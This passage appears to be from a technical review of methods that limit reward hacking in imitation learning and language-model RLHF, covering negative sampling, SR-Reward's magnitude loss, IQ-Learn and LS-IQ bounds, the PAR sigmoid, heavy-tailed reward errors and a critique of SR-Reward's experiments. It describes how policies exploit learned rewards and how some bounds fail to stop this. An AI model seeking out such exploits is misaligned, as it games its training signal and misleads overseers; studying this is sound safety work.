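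One way around this is to add noise to an *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents the response inside a language model. The noisy copies work as negatives only if they correspond to responses that a policy could write and get worse with distance from the original. But a vector between two embeddings may not represent any text, and the embedding of "the drug is safe" may be close to that of "the drug is not safe". The geometry is also less favourable than in robotics. With 4,096 coordinates, a common size, the shell's thickness is about 1% of its radius, and moving in the worst direction changes a linear reward about 64 times as much as typical noise of the same length.

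The decay formula would also need to change for reward models trained on comparisons. SR-Reward applies it to a vector length, which is never negative, but these models have an arbitrary zero, so many responses have negative scores. Multiplying a score of −2 by 0.5 gives −1, which would score the noisy copy higher than the original. Subtracting a penalty, as VINS does, avoids this.

*Limited Preference Data?* (2025) adds Gaussian noise to compressed embeddings to get more reward-model training data from few comparisons. Each noisy copy keeps the label of the original response, "preferred" or "rejected", whereas negative sampling assumes that noise makes a response worse. The method first trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each embedding into a shorter code and reconstructs it. It then adds noise to the codes, keeps the copies that the autoencoder rates as most likely,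 and turns them back into embeddings. This filter discards the unusual copies that a negative-sampling method would use.

The two assumptions can conflict. The method trains the reward model to score a noisy copy of the preferred response above the original rejected one. If the originals score 1 and 0.6 and a distance penalty reduces the copy's score to 0.5, the copy ranks below the rejected response instead. A consistent scheme would have to establish how much noise leaves a response's quality unchanged and penalise only larger perturbations.

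An engineer could also create negative samples by editing responses, for example by deleting a step from a proof, changing a figure or inserting a false claim, and train the reward model to lower its score according to the damage. Somebody would have to assess the damage, because the number of changed words is not a good measure of it. The edits would also have to be fluent. Shuffling words at random produces text that a trained language model would almost never write, so the reward model could learn to penalise bad grammar and still overrate a long, confident, wrong answer.

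*HARVE* (2026) uses directions derived from known exploits instead of random ones. It takes pairs of good and exploitative responses and keeps those where the reward model prefers the exploit. For each type of exploit, it sums the differences between the two responses' hidden representations to get a direction. The reward is a weighted sum of the hidden representation's entries, and the method subtracts the part of the weights that lies along these directions. At full strength, moving along them no longer changes the reward. This requires no retraining, but it also removes any useful information in the same directions, and it covers only exploits that someone has collected examples of.

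### The slope close to the demonstrations

Random negatives defend better against accidental errors than against deliberate search. When a policy imitates an expert imperfectly, its mistakes don't necessarily lead towards a false peak in the reward, so the average direction matters more than the worst one. Zhang and colleagues similarly point out that many applications of classifiers only need to keep the probability of an error below some threshold. If the reward falls in most directions around the demonstrations, a policy that drifts slightly can usually increase its reward by returning to them.

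Luo and colleagues' guarantee requires the right slope everywhere near the demonstrations. Training on random noise encourages that slope but doesn't ensure it in every direction. Restricting the search to actions close to the cloned one therefore also limits the policy's chances of finding a direction where the slope is wrong.

The restriction matters even when the policy has access to the true dynamics. In that setting, searching all actions cut success on Push with 200 demonstrations from 63.8% to 42.9%, probably because the wider search reached states whose values were overestimated. The wider search also sampled actions more thinly, which could explain part of the drop.

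## Soft upper bounds on reward size

A negative sample lowers a false peak only if it lands near that peak, and random noise in many dimensions rarely does. Limiting the size of rewards removes the need to find the peak, because the limit applies to all of the reward function's outputs. It does not distinguish deserved rewards from false ones among the high rewards that remain.

Engineers limit rewards in three ways. A *soft upper bound* is an extra loss that penalises large rewards while the reward function is being trained. The other two methods act on the finished function. A *hard clip* replaces every reward above a ceiling with the ceiling, and a *smooth transformation*, such as a sigmoid, compresses large rewards gradually. Suppose a reward function gives 500 to an input far from its training data. A clip at 1 turns this into 1, and a sigmoid turns it into almost exactly 1. A soft upper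 bound reduces it only if training on other inputs happens to lower the reward for this one too.

### The magnitude loss in SR-Reward

Azad and colleagues use a soft upper bound. Their *magnitude loss* is

$$\mathcal{L}_{mag} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\left[\max(r(s,a)-1,\,0)^2\right]$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the set of demonstrations. A reward of 0.9 costs nothing, a reward of 1.5 costs 0.25 and a reward of 3 costs 4. They report that this loss stabilised training, but no experiment leaves it out.

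The magnitude loss is averaged over demonstrations only, so it is zero for a reward function that gives 0.9 to every demonstrated pair and 500 to everything else. The loss affects the noisy copies' rewards only indirectly, because each copy's target is a fraction of its original's reward. Nothing in the training limits the reward on other inputs. The term "soft upper bound" is therefore misleading except on the demonstrations, where rewards are most trustworthy.

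On the demonstrations, the magnitude loss conflicts with the Bellman loss. SR-Reward's encoder produces 128 non-negative features that add up to 1 at every step. The paper does not state its discount factor, so assume the common value of 0.99. The entries of a vector that satisfies the Bellman equation then add up to $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, if the demonstration continues indefinitely. A vector with a given sum is shortest when all its entries are equal, so

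$$r(s,a) = \lVert M(s,a)\rVert_2 \ge \frac{100}{\sqrt{128}} \approx 8.8$$

Appending the actions can only make the vector longer, so every recorded pair should have a reward of at least 8.8, but the magnitude loss penalises any reward above 1. This conflict arises for any discount factor above about 0.91, because the smallest possible reward then exceeds 1. Even if the vector counted only the steps left in a recording, instead of treating demonstrations as endless, its length would have to exceed 1 whenever at least 12 steps remained.

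A model with a single number shows where training settles. Let the reward be $m$, and let each step contribute $1/\sqrt{128} \approx 0.088$, so that $m$ would be 8.8 without the penalty. The Bellman loss pulls $m$ towards $0.088 + 0.99m$, with that target held fixed during each update, and the magnitude loss pulls it towards 1. With equal weights, the pulls balance when

$$\left(m - 0.088 - 0.99m\right) + (m-1) = 0$$

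which gives $m \approx 1.08$. The Bellman loss has little force here because its target moves down together with $m$. At 1.08 the target is only 1.16, even though the true solution is 8.8. If the code averages the Bellman loss over the vector's entries instead of adding them up, the Bellman loss is weaker still and $m$ settles at about 1.001.

### What the penalty does to the reward's shape

The same calculation works for whole vectors. For a fixed Bellman target of length $L$ greater than 1, the two losses together are smallest when the vector points in the target's direction and has length $(L+1)/2$. The penalty thus removes half of the excess over 1 at every step through which the Bellman equation passes information back, so the influence of distant events fades much faster than it would from the discount factor alone.

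The effect appears in the earlier example of an arm that passes through distinct states and then holds a cube forever. As before, each state has its own feature, actions are left out, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The right-hand column assumes that training can adjust each state's vector without affecting the others.

| Steps before the goal | Reward without the penalty | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
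| 10 | 4.1 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 6.2 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 9.1 | 1.46 |
| 0 | 10.0 | 1.82 |

With the penalty, the reward is almost flat until the last few steps. The slope towards the goal was the most useful property of the vector's length in manipulation tasks, and the magnitude loss removes most of it. A trained network's reward may flatten less in practice, because the network shares weights between states and its features overlap. Dividing the unpenalised reward by a constant would keep rewards small without changing their ratios.

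### Why smaller rewards steady training

Rewards are usually limited because large ones can destabilise the critic's training. The critic's loss is a squared error, so if all rewards are ten times larger, the same relative error gives a loss a hundred times larger and gradients ten times larger. A learning rate that worked before may then overshoot. In the one-number model, an endless demonstration has a return of about 884 without the magnitude loss and 108 with it, so the critic's outputs, which start near zero, have to change much less when the magnitude loss is used.

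Rare large rewards also add variance. Suppose a step earns a reward of 1 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and a reward of 100 in the remaining case. The average is 1.1, but the variance is 9.8, all of it due to the rare case. Most batches of training data contain no reward of 100, and a batch that does contain one changes the critic's estimates sharply. Capping the reward at 1 removes the variance.

Reward clipping was already common in deep reinforcement learning before anyone used it against exploitation. In 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind trained the deep Q-network on dozens of Atari games whose scores had very different scales. They clipped positive rewards at 1 and negative rewards at −1, which allowed them to use the same learning rate for every game. The game score was already the true reward, so clipping could only distort it. If an agent earns 10 points for one event and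 200 for another, it receives a reward of 1 for each, so the clipped reward does not favour the second.

Fu and colleagues give the stability argument a theorem. If every reward lies strictly between −1 and 1, the return $G_t$ lies between $-1/(1-\gamma)$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$. The variance of any quantity is at most a quarter of its squared range, so

$$\mathrm{Var}[G_t] \le \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

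The theorem is correct, but its bound is very loose for the paper's experiments. They use a discount factor of 0.999, which makes the bound one million. A language model gets only one learned reward per response, so a reward between 0 and 1 contributes a variance of at most 0.25. Although the theorem explains why a bounded reward should be easier for a critic to learn, it applies equally to any method that keeps rewards within the same limits, so it is no reason to prefer one bounded function over another.

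### Penalties on implicit rewards

Some imitation methods need a bound for a more basic reason, because without one their learned reward has no finite solution. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, train only a value function $Q$ and compute the reward from it by rearranging the Bellman equation:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right]$$

where $V$ is the value of a state, including a bonus for choosing actions at random. For a fixed policy, each $Q$ function corresponds to exactly one reward function, as *RIZE* (2025) notes, so a limit on the reward is also a constraint on $Q$. Training looks for a reward that is high on the expert's behaviour and low on the policy's. Multiplying any such reward by ten makes the gap ten times wider, so the search needs a penalty on size to stop it.

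The penalty determines how the method measures the difference between the policy and the expert. Garg and colleagues show that limiting rewards to the range from $-R$ to $R$ amounts to minimising the *total variation distance*, which measures how much of the policy's probability would have to move to match the expert's, but not how far. If the policy and the expert never visit the same state, this distance is at its maximum whether they are a millimetre or a metre apart. Limiting the reward's slope instead gives the *Wasserstein distance*, which increases with how far the probability would have to move. A bound on reward size therefore cannot replace the distance-decayed targets of negative sampling, which reward a policy for returning from a small deviation.

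A third option is a penalty on the squared reward, and here it matters where the penalty applies. IQ-Learn's derivation places it on the expert's behaviour only. Let $d_E$ and $d_\pi$ be the frequencies with which the expert and the policy visit a state-action pair, and let $c$ be the penalty's weight. The best reward for that pair is then

$$r = \frac{1}{2c}\left(1 - \frac{d_\pi}{d_E}\right)$$

It can never exceed $1/2c$, but it has no lower limit, and where the expert never goes the penalty vanishes altogether. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, report that this version is unstable when actions are continuous. In practice IQ-Learn's implementation penalised squared rewards on an equal mixture of the expert's and the policy's behaviour. LS-IQ derives the best reward for that mixture:

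$$r = \frac{1}{c}\cdot\frac{d_E - d_\pi}{d_E + d_\pi}$$

which always lies between $-1/c$ and $1/c$. With $c = 0.5$, a pair that the policy visits 99 times as often as the expert gets a reward of −98 under the expert-only penalty and −1.96 under the mixture.

SR-Reward's magnitude loss is also averaged over demonstrations only, so it does not limit rewards elsewhere. In IQ-Learn, the missing limit results in rewards that are too low, because the objective pushes rewards down wherever the policy goes. SR-Reward trains without the policy's behaviour, and without a limit its rewards can be too high. Applying the magnitude loss to states the policy visits would add the missing limit, but it would require the policy to act during reward training, which SR-Reward is designed to avoid.

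When rewards are bounded, the critic's values can be bounded too. Al-Hafez and colleagues compute the smallest and largest possible values and clip the critic's targets to that range. For rewards between −2 and 2 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the range is −200 to 200. IQ-Learn's targets often fell outside the range. In tests on simulated walking and running robots, their method matched or outperformed the alternatives. In their ablations, a large part of the gain came from a related change, replacing the moving Bellman target on expert data with the maximum value.

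The LS-IQ paper also found that the position of zero within the reward range matters. IQ-Learn assigns a value of zero to states that end the episode. If each of the policy's own steps earns −2, the policy can avoid a long series of losses by ending the episode early. In a small test task, a moving point had to reach a green area, and the episode ended if it touched a red one. IQ-Learn did not reach the goal consistently. LS-IQ, which treated the policy's terminal states as earning the same reward as its other states forever, solved the task.

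The squared penalty keeps the learned reward from growing without limit, but it does not identify the true reward, because many different rewards would explain the same behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that the part of IQ-Learn's objective that fits the expert does not change when an arbitrary function of the state is added to $Q$ and the reward is changed to match.

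### A sigmoid around a reference response

For language models, the most detailed comparison of bounds is the one by Fu and colleagues. Their own method, *Preference As Reward* (PAR), subtracts the score of a reference response to the same prompt and applies a sigmoid:

$$r_{PAR} = \sigma(r - r_{ref}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-r_{ref})}}$$

The reference response comes from the model before reinforcement learning. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the result is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new response to the reference. A response that scores 3 above the reference gets 0.95 and one that scores 10 above gets 0.99995, so an exploit that raises the margin from 3 to 10 gains only 0.05.

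Subtracting the reference matters because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary and can differ between prompts. If every ordinary answer to a prompt scored 8, a sigmoid without the subtraction would give them all nearly 1, and the policy would learn almost nothing from that prompt. Fu and colleagues average over ten references by default. Using one worked about as well, but omitting the subtraction worked substantially worse.

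They trained Gemma2-2B for one pass through about 33,000 prompts with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), an algorithm that uses a critic. The reward model ranked about 70% of test pairs correctly. The table compares the final models. The win rate is how often another language model preferred the final model's responses to the starting model's on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, adjusted for response length. MT-Bench is a separate test scored from 0 to 10.

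| Method | Limits on the reward | Win rate | MT-Bench | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 50.0% | 4.56 | 899 |
| Unshaped reward | None | 0.1% | 1.93 | 2,008 |
| L2 penalty in reward-model training | None afterwards | 0.0% | 1.45 | 1,868 |
| Reward head separated from length | None | 0.0% | 1.36 | 3,672 |
| Standardised by running mean and deviation | None | 0.0% | 1.51 | 3,183 |
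| Clipped to running mean ± one deviation | Moving | 0.0% | 1.26 | 3,096 |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | Above only | 47.6% | 4.82 | 1,556 |
| Average of five reward models' weights | None | 60.7% | 4.73 | 1,073 |
| Min-max scaling | 0 to 1 | 67.0% | 4.88 | 1,159 |
| PAR | 0 to 1 | 70.8% | 5.06 | 1,207 |

Of the methods in this comparison, the L2 penalty is the most similar to SR-Reward's magnitude loss, since both act while the reward function is learned and leave its later outputs unbounded. The L2 penalty gave no protection. It had a small weight and was tested in a very different setting, so this result does not establish how the magnitude loss performs on robots, but it is consistent with the argument that a penalty on training data does not limit rewards outside that data.

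The failure of clipping is more surprising, because a simpler clip worked. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues capped the reward at fixed values such as 5, and lower ceilings reduced exploitation. The ceiling of the clip in the table follows the running mean, so it rises when the policy finds responses that score higher. Suppose the mean starts at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so the ceiling is 1. If typical responses later score 2 and the mean keeps up, the ceiling rises to 3. The clip limits the reward in every batch but never stops it from rising over training. Fu and colleagues do not test this explanation, but it accounts for the difference between their two results.

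Standardised rewards also failed, which bears on the variance argument. Their standard deviation is about 1 by construction, so their scale should suit a critic, but controlling the scale was evidently not enough here. By contrast, averaging the weights of five reward models worked fairly well without any bound.

### Compression and the penalty for leaving the starting model

Part of the benefit of a bound may come from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which PPO for language models usually includes in its training objective. The penalty equals a weight $b$ times the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ over the policy's responses $y$, where $\pi$ is the current policy and $\pi_0$ is the starting model. Dividing all rewards by 10 has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying $b$ by 10.

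A sigmoid shrinks gains in the raw score more as the score rises above the reference score. Its slope is 0.25 at the reference score, 0.045 at 3 above it and 0.0066 at 5 above it. Fu and colleagues set $b$, the weight of the penalty for departing from the starting model, to 0.005. For a small further gain, this is equivalent to using the raw score with a penalty weight of 0.02 at the reference score, 0.11 at 3 above it and 0.75 at 5 above it. The penalty therefore counts for more, relative to further gains in the raw score, as the score rises. Min-max scaling also raises the effective penalty weight when the range of observed scores exceeds 1, because it divides the reward by that range.

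Fu and colleagues found that raising the penalty weight from 0.01 to 0.1, without any transformation, also lowered the learned reward and improved the win rate. Their main comparison uses the same weight for every method, so it cannot separate the effect of the sigmoid's shape from that of the extra weight it gives the penalty. A fair test of the shape would compare the sigmoid with an unshaped reward whose penalty weight had been tuned equally carefully.

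The sigmoid also levels off at a point that nobody chose. Fu and colleagues compared the reward model's predicted preference with the judge's actual preferences and found that the two agreed until the prediction reached about 0.8, which corresponds to a score 1.4 above the reference. A policy that starts at 0.5 can therefore gain 0.3 while the scores are still reliable, and up to another 0.2 after they become unreliable. A steeper or shifted curve would divide the range differently, and Fu and colleagues leave the best rate of saturation open.

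The successful methods diverged during a second pass through the data, when win rates fell under min-max scaling and averaged reward models but stayed high under PAR. The paper describes the effect as a delay in exploitation, which gives engineers more time to stop training. PAR only slightly improved a run's best checkpoint, so someone who could measure true quality throughout training and stop at the right moment would gain much less from it than the table suggests.

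### Results without a critic

If bounds help by steadying the critic, they should help less in an algorithm without one, such as *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO). GRPO samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Fu and colleagues compared PAR with the unshaped reward under GRPO, PPO and A2C, an older algorithm with a critic, using four language models and a second dataset of conversations.

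With a critic, training on the unshaped reward sometimes failed completely. Under A2C, Gemma2-2B's win rate fell to 40%, compared with about 74% for PAR. Under PPO, Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero. In these runs, the learned reward first rose while the win rate declined or stalled, and then the learned reward collapsed too. Only the earlier phase is exploitation. Once the learned reward is also falling, the policy is no longer optimising it successfully, so a bound that prevents this collapse is fixing an optimisation problem.

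The effect was smaller under GRPO. Both rewards were stable for Gemma2-2B. For Llama3.1-8B, the win rate under the unshaped reward dropped from 68% to 52% as the learned reward climbed, while under PAR it ended at about 62%. PAR slowed this exploitation but did not stop it. For Qwen3-4B, the unshaped reward finished slightly ahead, with a win rate of 84% against 81% for PAR.

Fu and colleagues take this as support for the idea that PAR works largely by stabilising the critic. Another possible explanation is that GRPO's scaling undoes much of the sigmoid's compression. Take five responses that score 4.0, 4.2, 4.4, 4.6 and 4.8 above the reference. The sigmoid squeezes them into the range from 0.982 to 0.992, which should leave almost nothing to gain. But GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which has shrunk too, so the best response ends up 1.27 standard deviations above the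 group's average, compared with 1.41 for the raw scores. The policy therefore still has nearly the full incentive to increase the reward in a region where PAR was supposed to weaken that incentive. An experiment that divided by a fixed number instead of the group's standard deviation would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Bounds and wrong rankings

If a reward function gives an exploit a higher reward than good behaviour, bounding the reward cannot reverse that ranking. A strictly increasing transformation such as a sigmoid preserves the ranking, and a clip can at most turn it into a tie.

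Suppose that in a task with many steps, a false region gives a reward of 1 per step after clipping, and correct behaviour gives 0.9. At $\gamma = 0.99$, staying in the false region forever has a return of 100, and behaving correctly has a return of 90. Before clipping, the false region might have given 50 per step, for a return of 5,000. Clipping has then reduced the advantage of exploitation from 4,910 to 10, but exploitation is still the best policy under the learned reward. The smaller advantage may slow the policy's move towards exploitation, and a modest penalty for unusual behaviour is more likely to outweigh it.

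A bound can change the best policy when the false reward is brief. Suppose correct behaviour again earns 0.9 per step, and the policy can leave it for 20 steps to collect a single false reward of 500 after ten steps. The detour loses 16.4 in discounted reward and gains 452. With rewards capped at 1, it gains only 0.9, so the best policy is to continue the correct behaviour. Caps therefore protect well against isolated spikes in a reward function, but poorly against a broad region of moderately inflated rewards, like the space above the cube where the gripper hovered.

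Capping rewards is also more harmful for plateaus than for spikes, because a cap low enough to neutralise a plateau would remove the reward difference between adequate and excellent behaviour. Under PAR, a response that scores 4 above the reference gets a reward of 0.982, and one that scores 6 above it gets 0.998. If the higher score is deserved, this small difference leaves the policy with little incentive to pursue it.

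### How far a bounded reward can move a policy

For a language model trained with a KL penalty, a bound on the reward also limits how much more likely any response can become. At the best policy, the quantity $r(y) - b\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ must be the same for every response, since otherwise moving a little probability from one response to another would improve the objective. It follows that

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/b}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'}\pi_0(y')\,e^{r(y')/b}$$

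If all rewards lie within a range of width $R$, then $Z$ is at least $e^{r_{min}/b}$, where $r_{min}$ is the lowest reward, and the numerator is at most $\pi_0(y)\,e^{(r_{min}+R)/b}$. Therefore

$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} \le e^{R/b}$$

With $R = 1$ and $b = 0.1$, no response can become more than about 22,000 times as likely as it was under the starting model. An exploit that the starting model produces once in a billion responses would appear at most about once in 45,000.

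The limit gives much less protection against exploits that the starting model already produces occasionally. If a family of exploitative responses starts with a probability of one in 10,000, and everything else gets the lowest possible reward, the family can grow to 69% of the policy's output. PAR does better than this worst case because the starting model's responses have an average reward of about 0.5, so an exploit's reward can exceed that average by at most 0.5. The family's probability can then grow by a factor of at most $e^{5}$, or about 148, which keeps it below 1.5%.

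The strength of the bound depends on the penalty weight $b$. The main PAR experiments use $b = 0.005$, which makes $e^{1/b}$ about $10^{87}$, too large to constrain the policy in practice. The best policy under that objective could concentrate on almost any response, so the protection in those experiments must have come from the flattening of the reward and the limited length of training.

### Heavy-tailed errors

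Without a bound on the reward, the KL penalty may provide no protection. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, 2024), which Fu and colleagues cite, shows that the penalty can fail when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are relatively common.

Suppose, for example, that the starting model produces a response with an error above $x$ with probability $1/x^2$, so that errors above a million have a probability of one in a trillion. If the policy produces such responses 0.1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its average learned reward rises by at least 1,000. The KL divergence is only about 0.02, because the enormous change in probability affects so few responses, and at $b = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.002. Yet 99.9% of the policy's responses are no better than the starting model's. If the errors had an exponential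 tail, with a probability of $e^{-x}$ above $x$, responses with the same one-in-a-trillion probability would have errors of about 28, and the same change would raise the average by only about 0.03.

A bound stops this strategy from working. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, producing the rare responses 0.1% of the time gains at most 0.001, which is less than the penalty of 0.002. A fixed clip or a sigmoid has this effect regardless of how the errors were distributed beforehand, but a soft upper bound like SR-Reward's does not, because it leaves the tail unchanged.

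Bounded rewards also make exploitation easier to notice. If no response can gain more than 1, a policy has to change at least 30% of its responses to raise its average reward by 0.3, so a person who reads twenty of them will almost certainly see some changed ones. With an unbounded reward, a person could read hundreds of responses from the policy in the heavy-tailed example and find nothing unusual.

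## What the SR-Reward experiments show

In offline training, SR-Reward performed about as well as the true reward on running tasks and often better on robot-hand tasks. It also beat behavioural cloning on two difficult manipulation tasks. But when Azad and colleagues used it to train an agent online, the agent did notably worse than one trained on the true reward. Offline training gives a policy little chance to exploit a learned reward, so the offline results are better evidence that the method produces good policies than that it prevents exploitation. All the results come from the team that developed the method, and there appears to be no published replication.

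### Scores in offline training

Azad and colleagues trained policies with f-DVL and SparseQL on datasets of expert demonstrations, using SR-Reward to supply the rewards. The running and hand tasks come from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. Each task had five runs with different random seeds, and each run lasted one million gradient steps, or two million for the ManiSkill2 arm tasks.

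On D4RL, a random policy scores 0 and a reference expert scores 100. The ManiSkill2 score combines success and speed. A failed attempt scores 0, a success after 150 steps (about the expert's time) scores 100, and a success at the limit of 500 steps scores 59. The ManiSkill2 datasets contain no rewards, so those tasks have no comparison with the true reward. The table shows the mean and standard deviation over the five runs for seven of the eleven tasks.

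| Task | Cloning | f-DVL, true reward | f-DVL, SR-Reward | SparseQL, true reward | SparseQL, SR-Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 104.9 ± 1.6 | 104.7 ± 0.4 | 103.8 ± 2.0 | 106.2 ± 1.4 | 106.0 ± 0.8 |
| Walker2d | 71.4 ± 15.0 | 84.4 ± 14.5 | 78.5 ± 5.5 | 84.0 ± 13.8 | 74.5 ± 7.9 |
| Hammer | 114.3 ± 4.6 | 90.5 ± 10.3 | 111.5 ± 9.7 | 71.3 ± 18.5 | 117.2 ± 3.7 |
| Relocate | 93.2 ± 4.2 | 92.4 ± 4.4 | 88.2 ± 7.3 | 80.7 ± 8.2 | 90.9 ± 7.0 |
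| PickCube | 91.8 ± 4.2 | – | 88.8 ± 5.7 | – | 96.7 ± 2.2 |
| StackCube | 51.4 ± 4.0 | – | 70.7 ± 12.6 | – | 71.0 ± 18.4 |
| TurnFaucet | 20.3 ± 1.3 | – | 35.4 ± 6.8 | – | 51.6 ± 9.4 |

In the four running tasks, the true reward scored higher than SR-Reward in all eight comparisons, though always by less than the larger of the two standard deviations. With SparseQL, SR-Reward averaged 93.1, almost no better than the 92.8 for cloning, which uses no reward. The true reward averaged 96.8.

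In the four hand tasks, SparseQL averaged 104.3 with SR-Reward and 84.8 with the true reward. Azad and colleagues conclude that good rewards for complex tasks are hard to design by hand. But the score is the total true reward, so a policy trained on the true reward was trained to maximise its score. The low score means that SparseQL had trouble learning from the true reward, perhaps because of the reward's scale. Cloning, which ignores rewards, averaged 97.3. With f-DVL, the true reward averaged 97.4 and SR-Reward 99.0, so most of the difference is specific to SparseQL.

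The clearest gains over cloning are on StackCube and TurnFaucet, which require more precision than PickCube, but with only five runs, the size of these gains is very uncertain. A rough 95% confidence interval for SparseQL's advantage on StackCube, calculated from the published means and deviations, is −3 to 42 points, which includes zero. The interval is 20 to 43 points for SparseQL on TurnFaucet and 4 to 35 points for f-DVL on StackCube. The full method therefore likely improves on cloning in the harder tasks, but the improvement could come from the learned reward or from some other difference between the two.

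Even where policies trained on SR-Reward perform as well as policies trained on the true reward, the two rewards need not be similar. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), policies trained on a learned reward earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward in two simple grid worlds, although the two rewards had very different values. In a modified world, the same learned reward would have led the agent to an object that destroys the goal.

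### Success with the wrong reward

Offline algorithms can succeed even when the reward is wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms. They used the true reward and three wrong ones: zero at every step, a random number between 0 and 1, and the true reward with its sign reversed. On several datasets for Hopper, a one-legged robot that must move forward without falling, agents trained on wrong rewards often did better than cloning and sometimes better than agents trained on the true reward. They also stayed upright for longer.

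Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism in the algorithms combined with favourable data. Offline algorithms commonly penalise actions that lead outside the data. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem

$$\max_\pi V^\pi_{\tilde r} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^\pi_c \le 0$$

where $V^\pi_{\tilde r}$ is the policy's expected return under the wrong reward $\tilde r$, and $V^\pi_c$ is its expected return under a cost $c(s,a)$ that equals 1 for state-action pairs missing from the data and 0 for all others. The constraint covers the future as well as the present, so the policy has to avoid familiar actions that lead to unfamiliar states later. Li and colleagues call this tendency the *survival instinct*. The reward only matters for choosing among the policies that stay within the data.

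In an example grid world, an agent should reach a key and avoid lava. Recordings stop when the agent touches lava, while an agent that reaches the key can stay there forever. A pessimistic algorithm favours behaviour that the agent can continue for a long time without leaving the data, so it goes to the key under all three wrong rewards. Behaviour cloning fails because it also copies the bad recordings.

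If an optimal expert produced the data, an algorithm that stays within the data can only follow the expert, so any reward leads to good behaviour. This mostly held in the experiments. On the Walker2d and HalfCheetah expert data, all five algorithms reached expert-level scores with wrong rewards. On the Hopper expert data, three did well and two scored lower. One of those two was IQL, whose ideas f-DVL and SparseQL build on.

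The scores that SR-Reward achieved on expert data in the running tasks are therefore weak evidence that it is an informative reward. Li and colleagues recommend training every offline algorithm on wrong rewards as well, and they use the results to estimate how far the data alone determine good behaviour:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{\hat J^*}{\max\left(\hat J^* - \min(J_{zero}, J_{random}, J_{negative}),\ 0\right)}$$

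Here $\hat J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible true return, and the other terms are the true returns after training on each wrong reward. If $\hat J^*$ is 100 and the lowest of the three true returns is 80, the bias is 5. ATAC, one of the pessimistic algorithms, had infinite bias on the expert datasets for Hopper and Walker2d, because even the lowest of those returns was at least as high as $\hat J^*$.

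Data that mix expert and mediocre behaviour offer a better test of a reward. When Li and colleagues used such a dataset for HalfCheetah, performance fell as the reward became less like the true one. Azad and colleagues also trained on mixed data in the running tasks and found that SR-Reward performed about as well as the true reward, but so did cloning. Their result therefore does not show that the learned reward helped the policy tell good behaviour from mediocre behaviour. SR-Reward cannot directly make that distinction because it treats all demonstrations as equally good.

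Their other offline comparisons have the same limitation. When they reduced the number of demonstrations from 500 to as few as 10, performance declined with every method. They attribute this to the offline algorithms needing more data, not to a worse learned reward. In the Door task, an f-DVL policy trained on SR-Reward took similar actions to one trained on the true reward. But they compared the policies on observations from the offline dataset, where any two policies that had learned to imitate the data should agree. Comparing them on states outside the data would provide more evidence about the rewards.

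The wrong-reward results cast less doubt on the ManiSkill2 results. Li and colleagues tested 15 robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, a manipulation benchmark. For each task, they recorded 10 attempts by a scripted policy and 100 by the same policy with Gaussian noise added, then tested the trained agents on 50 new goals. ATAC and another pessimistic algorithm, PSPI, clearly beat cloning on some tasks despite wrong rewards, so a gain over cloning on a manipulation task does not prove that the reward was informative. But the Meta-World data included failures, which gave the algorithms something to avoid, and IQL with wrong rewards was often slightly worse than cloning. Nothing in these experiments suggests that a wrong reward would give SparseQL a 20- or 30-point advantage on expert demonstrations.

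Training SparseQL on ManiSkill2 with a reward of zero would show whether the improvement comes from the learned reward, and it requires no rewards in the dataset. If every step earns the same reward and the data don't mark where episodes end, no recorded action looks better than another, so an algorithm of this kind should weight them all equally and behave like cloning. A score near 51 on StackCube would support the learned reward, while a score near 71 would mean the improvement came from elsewhere.

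### Choosing the best checkpoint

All these scores come from each run's best policy rather than its last. Every 10,000 steps, Azad and colleagues measured the current policy's true return over 25 attempts. They kept the policy with the highest average and reported its score over 50 new attempts. Using new attempts prevents lucky results in the original 25 from inflating the score, but the score does not show how the policy performed during the rest of training.

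This is a serious limitation for a study of exploitation, because it would hide a late decline in the true return. If a policy reached 71 a quarter of the way through training and ended at 20, the table would list 71. Fu and colleagues' language-model experiments show how much the choice of checkpoint can matter, since PAR improved a run's best checkpoint only slightly but greatly improved the final one.

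Choosing the best checkpoint also favours unstable methods. A ManiSkill2 run has 200 checkpoints. Suppose two methods have the same average quality, but the standard deviation between checkpoints is 10 points for one and 2 for the other. If the checkpoints were independent and the measurements exact, the best of 200 would be about 27 points above average for the unstable method and 5 for the stable one. This 22-point difference is slightly larger than SparseQL's advantage over cloning on StackCube. The real effect is probably smaller because successive checkpoints resemble each other, but its size cannot be determined from the published means.

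SR-Reward is intended for settings where an engineer cannot measure the true reward and may not be able to try out policies at all. But selecting from 200 checkpoints with 25 attempts each requires running 5,000 attempts and measuring their success. The average score over the last few checkpoints, or the score at a step chosen before training, would be a fairer figure for this engineer.

### Tests of the negative samples

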